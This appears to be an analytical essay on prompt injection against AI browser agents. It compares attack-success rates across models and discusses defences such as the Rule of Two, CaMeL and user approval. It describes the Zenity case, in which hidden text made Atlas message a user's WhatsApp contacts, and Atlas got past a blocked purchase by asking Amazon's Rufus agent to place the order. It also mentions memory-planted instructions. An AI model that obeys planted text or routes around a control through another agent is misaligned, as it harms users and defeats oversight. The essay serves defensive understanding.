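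- In August the security firm Zenity showed that hidden Hebrew text on a fake newsletter page could make Atlas send a message to every contact in the user's WhatsApp account.

Zenity also tried to make Atlas buy a tablet on Amazon. Atlas added a delivery address and put the tablet in the basket, but OpenAI's controls stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus responded as if the customer had asked (NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*). A control that stops an agent from taking an action can therefore fail if the agent can ask another agent to take it.

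Switching to a competitor would not have solved the problem. *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Atlas had the most protections of all the browser tools Zenity examined. OpenAI said that it had strengthened Atlas after Zenity's report in January, that it would retire the browser on 9 August 2026, and that the browser functions in the new ChatGPT app had the same protections. It did not describe the retirement as a response to the attacks in its statement.

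These three demonstrations support Gartner's view that a logged-in browser agent was too easy to misuse, but they don't refute OpenAI's view that the risk to ordinary users could be kept tolerable. Researchers carried out all three and didn't measure how often users came to harm.

### How often current agents are fooled

Newer models are much harder to fool than those of 2025, but the tests differ too much to rank the models reliably. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports on a related OpenAI model. The Gemini 4 Argon figure comes from an independent tracker described by iAfrica, and Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists results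 for older models on a different test. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | — | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | — | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | — | Off | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | — | On | 0% |
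| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | — | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | — | — | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Independent tracker | 15 | — | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | LivePI | — | Off | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | LivePI | — | Off | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI | — | Off | 29.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newest model in this line, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in its *System Card* (2026). But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so the upgrade is no reason to drop other safeguards.

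Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% aren't directly comparable, because the attacks were different, even though both tests came from Gray Swan and allowed 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's, so OpenAI's was probably harder. Astra's rate was a little under a third of Sol's on OpenAI's set, and the same ratio would put Astra at about 6% on Anthropic's. That is a rough guess, since the ratio may not carry over and the safeguards may have differed.

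Astra's 0.21% is an average per query, so it can't be compared with a rate that counts any success within 15 attempts. GPT-6 Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra, if OpenAI tested both the same way. A deployer therefore needs results for the exact model it plans to use, not just for the best one in the family.

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser test, which is impressive, but the test covered only 129 scenarios. By the rule used earlier for audits, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The safeguards in this test check what the agent reads for injections and use a separate program to review risky actions. Such safeguards don't always help this much. For Opus 4.6, they reduced the chance of a successful attack within 200 attempts on a graphical interface only from 78.6% to 57.1%, VentureBeat reported. In the browser tests of late 2025,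 they cut the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, according to Anthropic.

Google has published fewer prompt injection results than Anthropic or OpenAI. VentureBeat compared several developers' safety documents and found results for four kinds of use from Anthropic, one from OpenAI, and none for Google's Gemini 3 models. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, agrees with OpenAI that companies cannot solve prompt injection permanently. PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark whose attacks have worked on another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding such attacks, but if the claim is true, a perfect score on another benchmark may mean only that its attacks were too weak.

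Some alarming figures don't measure how often an attack hidden in untrusted text succeeds. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives a success rate of 88.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the attacker there was the user, who persuaded the model over several messages. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that only 11% of 100 agents on the market withstood a single hostile document. That figure counts products, so it doesn't mean that 89% of attempts succeed.

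### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Because no model resists every attack, some experts prefer to limit which abilities an agent has at once. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison named three that he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into stealing data, so Willison advises people never to combine them. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft.

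Meta turned the idea into its "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent may do no more than two of the following in one session without supervision:

- process untrusted input;
- use private data or sensitive systems;
- communicate with the outside or change anything.

If a task requires all three abilities, the agent's actions need a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's third ability is broader than Willison's because it includes changes that send no data out, such as deleting a file.

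| Agent | Untrusted text | Private data | Can send or change things | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises email, with no way to send data out | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fills in web forms while logged out | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deletes and files email but can't send data out | Yes | Yes | Change only | Allowed | Needs supervision |
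| Browses while logged in to email and chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Avoid | Needs supervision |

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected that two abilities can be enough to cause harm. In its diagram, Meta had labelled an agent "safe" if it could read untrusted input and change things but had no access to private data. Such an agent could still publish spam or damage a shared website, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

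An agent that can only read can still cause harm. A planted email could make the summariser falsely report that a supplier has a new bank account, and the user might then send money to it. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's answers. Both rules are best understood as protection against a particular kind of disaster, and a deployer still has to consider other risks.

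The rules are also harder to apply than they look. A company's own customer database contains text that customers typed, so it may be less trustworthy than it seems. EchoLeak showed that an assistant can send information even without a "send" button, which some people had assumed was impossible. Meta's limit applies to one session, but the University of Washington researchers found that a web page could plant instructions in an agent's memory that took effect after the page had closed. A new session is therefore a fresh start only if the agent's memory contains nothing from the old one.

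### Designs that separate reading from acting

A company can sometimes keep all three abilities if it stops untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting:

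1. One model sees only her request. It writes a short program: find the meeting notes, take Bob's address and the document's name from them, fetch the document and send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and picks out the address and the name. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software compares this record with fixed security rules. If an outsider could have edited the notes that supplied the address, it can refuse to send the document or ask the user.

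A sentence planted in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notes. The sentence could still make the second model pick out the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the design also needs the checks in step 4.

An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents on everyday office work. An undefended agent completed 84%, or about seven more tasks. CaMeL also exchanged nearly three times as much text with its models, which makes each task slower and more expensive. For many companies, this would be a reasonable tradeoff for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

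CaMeL's guarantee covers only what its security rules cover, and somebody has to write those rules. The guarantee doesn't prevent false summaries. CaMeL also works poorly when the agent can't know what to do until it has read the untrusted text, as when a user asks it to do whatever her landlord requests in an email. People often want to delegate this sort of task, so some users may lose more than the average of seven points.

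Filters can make an agent much less useful. PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags as suspicious, including any information the agent needed from it. Help Net Security reports that, under one attack, an agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. An attacker who can't steal anything could still stop the agent's work by sending suspicious messages.

Training seems to interfere less with ordinary tasks. PIPETTE, a method from the same report, trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. A small model trained this way completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.86% before. But attackers who kept revising their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 known weak spots. PIPETTE therefore suits an agent whose errors would do little harm, while one that handles medical records or payments has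 a greater need for fixed rules like CaMeL's.

### Approval by habit

Asking the user before a risky action is the simplest safeguard, and tests suggest it helps. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to pause for confirmation, for example before a purchase. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra, which made fewer such mistakes without the policy, improved less, from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

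These tasks used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so the results are mostly about accidents. A planted instruction could also persuade the model not to ask. Zenity's researchers therefore want fixed barriers instead of relying on the model to judge whether an action is safe. For example, software can hold every outgoing payment until the user approves it, which works even when the model is completely fooled.

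Even then, the user has to read the request. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that users get a lot of practice at saying yes. If an agent asks 40 times a day, a user sees 10,000 requests in a working year. If one of them is malicious, she will on average have approved about 5,000 harmless ones before she sees it.

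Research on browser warnings suggests that the design of a request affects how people respond to it. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings shown to real users. People clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33.0% of Firefox's, which took more effort to dismiss. The browsers also differed in their users and settings, so design may not explain the whole gap.

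Deployers can make approval more meaningful by having agents ask for it less often. Anthropic said in 2025 that confining Claude Code to certain files and websites had cut its permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. If the agent above asked only before irreversible actions, perhaps twice a day, its user would see 500 requests a year instead of 10,000. Each request should also show what data the agent will send and where, because a user can't judge a request from the words "Send email?" alone.

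### Is a tightly restricted agent worth having?

Developers' tests suggest that agents can save a lot of work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that one early tester moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks.

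These are the developers' own figures, and impressive examples may not be typical. People can also misjudge how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. A company still has reason to time the work itself, because the programmers' own estimates were wrong.

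Restrictions reduce an agent's benefit, sometimes to nothing. Suppose a task takes a person ten minutes, and an agent doing it asks for approval five times. If the user glances at each request for ten seconds, she saves over nine minutes but provides little protection. If she spends two minutes on each, she saves no time. In the University of Washington study, Firefox's AI mode had some of the stronger security features, but it was also the most limited of the seven products.

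Some critics think most people should not use browser agents yet. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, suggested in December 2025 that the risk of an AI system is roughly its autonomy multiplied by its access. He thought browser agents had moderate autonomy and very high access, and that their everyday benefits didn't yet justify the risk. Better models have weakened this argument because they are more useful and attacks on them succeed less often, although an attacker can also do more with a more capable agent.

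A company can often keep most of the benefit by splitting the work between agents. One agent could read incoming email and draft replies, with no way to send them or load anything from the web. An employee would read each draft before sending it. Another agent could research suppliers on the open web without access to any company account. Neither agent could leak the company's files by itself, though a false statement could still mislead either one.

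Whether these restrictions are worth their cost depends on the company. Suppose an unrestricted agent saves each of 1,000 employees $5,000 a year and the split version saves $2,500. The restrictions then cost the company $2.5 million a year, which is more than they save if they prevent one $1 million leak a year. But if a single email could fool every copy of the agent and expose 1,000 mailboxes, at a cost of $50 million, the restrictions would pay for themselves by preventing one such leak every 20 years. A freelance designer with one mailbox and few secrets has much less to lose, so she could reasonably accept a risk that a bank should not.
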